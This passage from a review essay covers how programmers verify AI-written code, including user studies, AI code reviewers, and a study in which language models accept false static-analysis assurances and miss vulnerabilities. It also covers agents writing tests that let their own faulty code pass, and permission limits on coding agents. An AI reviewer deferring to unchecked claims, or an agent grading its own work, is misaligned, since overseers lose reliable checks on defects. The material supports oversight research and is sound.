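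Eighteen people, most of them students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe, 31 percent fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01).

Some of the reduction probably came from better options rather than better checking. The ordinary assistant suggested only a weak way of protecting passwords, and every solution written with it protected them insecurely. HiLDe listed stronger methods. However, nobody using HiLDe fixed a flaw that let an attacker use a file-system shortcut to leave the permitted folder. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed this flaw completely after reading outside documentation. A list of alternatives may therefore be less useful when it leaves out the right one.

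Participants took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion from HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds for the ordinary assistant. Whole tasks took 30 percent longer, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The extra time was about three minutes or less for each vulnerability avoided, which is worthwhile. But the researchers chose tasks that tend to produce insecure code, so the extra time per vulnerability avoided would be higher in ordinary work.

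Participants were about equally confident in their code with both assistants (4.4 and 4.5 out of 5). The paper states that they trusted AI code more after using HiLDe, but its averages (3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 without) suggest the opposite.

HiLDe encourages people to think, but they can still accept a suggestion without opening the list. A stricter tool could make programmers predict what the code will do, explain it or justify their choice before accepting it. Measures that force people to think had mixed results outside programming. In the beginner study by Zi and colleagues, students predicted each function's output before reading its code and still made many mistakes. The study had no group that skipped the prediction, so it is unclear whether predicting helped.

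Predictions have an advantage over explanations and justifications because a computer can compare a predicted output with the real one. A programmer asked to explain faulty code can simply repeat the assistant's description of it.

### Tests written apart from the code

A programmer can write a prediction about code as a test, which a computer can check. For example, a test can check that a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 total zero in every version of a billing function. The test turns a silent defect into a visible failure, which participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified.

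*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) studied TiCoder, a workflow that uses tests to clarify what the programmer wants. In an experiment with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to evaluate AI code correctly and reported less mental effort. The improvement in evaluation is better evidence than a change in opinion, but the sample was very small. In a separate simulation, the share of tasks that models solved correctly rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five interactions. However, the simulation used an idealised substitute for the programmer, and a real programmer would sometimes approve a wrong test.

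Tests are much less useful if the agent that wrote the code also writes them. An agent that misunderstood the instructions may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests. It may also read the faulty code and treat its output as correct. In the billing example, it could write a test that gives 20 as the correct total for a charge of 20 and a refund of 20, and the faulty function would pass.

Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 requirements in every 100. If a colleague writes the tests and independently misunderstands 5 in 100, the code and the tests will both be wrong about only 1 requirement in 400. If the agent writes the tests and repeats its misunderstandings, both will be wrong about 5 in 100, which is 20 times as many.

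Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Huang and colleagues, which found that when a model's instructions contained incorrect code, the tests it wrote were substantially less accurate and substantially worse at detecting bugs. It is therefore safer to write tests from the requirements before the code exists, or to have a separate agent write them without seeing the code. A person who knows the requirements should still decide the expected answers, because two agents based on the same model may share a misunderstanding.

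Programmers can also check that their tests detect faults. The woman in Ferris and Bonilla's case study, who built a healthcare system with agents, had faults deliberately recreated to confirm that the relevant tests failed. This can expose a test that always passes. But the study covers a single case with no comparison, so it can't show that the practice reduced defects in her system.

Even good tests cover only what their writer thought of. In the HiLDe experiment, the code passed all the supplied tests in 70 of 72 attempts, yet much of it was insecure. Type checks, which confirm that code uses the right kinds of data, are narrower still. They would catch a function that adds a name to a price, but would probably have missed all six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, because those functions returned the right kind of data with the wrong content.

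### Seeing values while the code runs

Running code takes effort, so programmers often just read it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested an editor that shows a program's values beside each line and updates them after every change. Eight participants used it, and nine used a version in which they had to run the code themselves. In two tasks, they chose from five AI suggestions and could edit them. None of the suggestions was fully correct in the first task, and two were correct in the second.

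All six failures to evaluate the suggestions correctly occurred in the group without live values. In the first task, three people submitted wrong code without noticing the error, and in the second, three ran out of time before they finished checking. The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and to settle ties alphabetically. One of the three who got it wrong never ran the code, and the other two tried only one suggestion on the supplied example. One of those two had relied on a comment that wrongly described the code as settling ties alphabetically.

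All three failures in each task were in the group without live values. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.206 for each), and with so few failures it could not have been. The paper's claim that live values can reduce over-reliance is plausible but needs a larger experiment. The evidence that live values changed behaviour is firmer. In the second task, participants with live values spent 14 percent of their time in the panel where they read suggestions, compared with 30 percent for the others.

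Live values, like any other example, only show how the code handles the input it was given. If that input contains no tie, the display will look right whether or not the code settles ties correctly.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is most useful if it detects faults the first one misses. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), human and AI reviewers find different bugs. People were better at spotting problems that would make code hard to maintain, while AI agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. An agent's odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required running the code or knowing the rest of the project. A human reviewer can therefore add most by checking how a change affects the rest of the system.

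Giving reviewers AI assistance may not have the same effect as adding an independent reviewer. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance increased the number of minor issues reviewers raised, but not the number of serious defects they found. They suggest that the assistance may draw reviewers' attention to easier problems, much as false alerts misdirected students in the prescribing experiment.

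Records from real projects mostly show how developers respond to AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted 36.2 percent of the functional defects that CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, raised, and puts false positives at 35.8 percent. Human reviewers rarely comment on such defects, so the accepted ones could be a gain, but developers have to spend time rejecting the false positives.

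Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed about 54,700 comments by AI reviewers on public projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said the problem had been dealt with, and 71 percent of the comments they labelled qualified. But a developer can resolve a comment by following bad advice. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code. Such comments may be more helpful or just easier to accept. The study did not measure whether the changes fixed real faults, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

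### When AI reviewers trust other tools

AI reviewers can also rely too much on automated advice. Some receive notes from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models notice when these notes are wrong. The models judged whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable. Each function came in two versions, one with a real vulnerability and one in which programmers had fixed it.

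The researchers added two kinds of false notes. False assurances said that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and false alarms said that a fixed function lacked a check it contained. The models could disprove both kinds by reading the code.

One model, deepseek-chat, detected fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances (64 percent) than when given true notes about the same operations (75 percent). It correctly cleared 79 percent of fixed functions with false alarms and 67 percent with true notes, apparently because the false alarms led it to look for the check and find it. It disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances.

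Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the models' verdicts towards its claim:

assurance shift = P(judged safe | false assurance) − P(judged safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(judged vulnerable | false alarm) − P(judged vulnerable | true notes)

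Uneven deference is measured as the assurance shift minus the alarm shift. This test was chosen before it was run on seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable", which counts as a negative shift. The difference was therefore 16 points (interval, 10 to 24; figures are rounded). One of the seven models did not follow the pattern, as it judged most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed.

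A false assurance is like a "Normal ECG" label on an abnormal tracing, since both give the reader a reason to stop looking. The models could often detect the false claims when they checked them. When asked to verify each claim separately, deepseek-chat rejected 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. Most of its uneven deference therefore seems to come from not checking the claims.

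Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 percent in the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 percent in new functions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked this method because it did best of four on the first set, so its success there was probably partly luck.

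A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then judged the function using a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent (p = 0.002) and did not reduce its accuracy with true notes. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78 to 84 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests to the model.

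This is direct evidence that one AI reviewer missed fewer vulnerabilities, but the researchers invented the assurances and gave the models each function in isolation. A real analysis tool would make different, and probably fewer, mistakes. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, so an AI reviewer may not need them.

### Limiting the harm of missed faults

Some faults will get past every reviewer, so programmers also need to limit the damage from missed faults. Keeping each code change small helps with this and makes faults easier to find. AI reviewers found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed different kinds of edit, and users of coding agents report similar difficulty. A small change is also easier to remove without losing other work. But splitting up a change does not reduce the total amount of code to check, and it can hide a fault that arises only when two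 parts interact.

Restricted permissions can prevent damage even when nobody notices a mistake. An agent that can't open the customer database can't delete it, even if the programmer approves commands carelessly. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from completing a line to starting tasks on their own. Once an agent can run commands, a mistake can damage the programmer's computer or connected services. When people approve only the finished work, a fault can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. Most of the defences Jha and colleagues reviewed rely on a model's judgement, and they list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an unsolved research problem.

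In Ferris and Bonilla's case, file permissions and the system's design kept the agents from accessing real patient data. New code went first to a private copy of the system, where the operator could try it before approving its release. Automated checks need limits too. One monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice.

Making code changes easy to reverse reduces the harm from faults that someone notices. If a team releases a new billing function to 100 customers before the other 9,900, a mistake found on the first day affects at most 100 people. A defect that nobody notices will still reach everyone. Some harm is also permanent, since restoring the old code does not make a leaked password secret again.

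None of this is evidence that programmers accept fewer faults. Limiting permissions and making changes reversible reduce the harm from an accepted fault, so they still help when checking fails.

### How to spend one hour of review

Suppose a programmer has one hour to review five changes written by an agent. The programmer can rank them by dividing the value of each check (the expected loss it avoids, as in the earlier rule) by the time it takes. The figures below are invented, with losses in minutes of work.

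| Change | Chance of a fault | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Time to check | Value of the check | Value per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete old database records | 4% | 50% | 9,000 | 15 | 180 | 12 |
| Calculate refunds | 10% | 80% | 1,500 | 15 | 120 | 8 |
| Control access to customer accounts | 5% | 60% | 6,000 | 30 | 180 | 6 |
| Produce an internal report | 15% | 80% | 300 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
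| Adjust a page layout | 20% | 90% | 30 | 15 | 5.4 | 0.36 |

The programmer should check the first three changes, which takes exactly an hour and avoids an expected loss of 480 minutes. Starting with the changes most likely to contain a fault would use the hour on the layout, the report and the refunds, and would avoid an expected loss of only about 161 minutes. Checking the report is worthwhile, since it takes 30 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 36, but other checks make better use of the hour. The layout isn't worth checking even if the programmer has time to spare.

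These estimates don't need to be precise. Checking the report would have to be worth more than five times the estimate before it deserved the time spent checking access to customer accounts. The bigger danger is that the programmer misses a risk completely, for example by treating a change as a layout adjustment when it also displays private data.

The programmer may do best to spend part of the hour making sure a mistake can be undone. Deleting the old records without a check has an expected loss of 0.04 × 9,000 = 360 minutes, and spending 15 minutes checking the code halves it, saving 180 minutes. If the programmer instead spends those 15 minutes confirming that a backup can restore the records, and this reduces the loss from a mistake to 600 minutes, the expected loss falls to 0.04 × 600 = 24 minutes, saving 336 minutes. This works only if the programmer restores some records from the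 backup as a test, rather than relying on the kind of backup monitor that proved misleading in Ferris and Bonilla's case.
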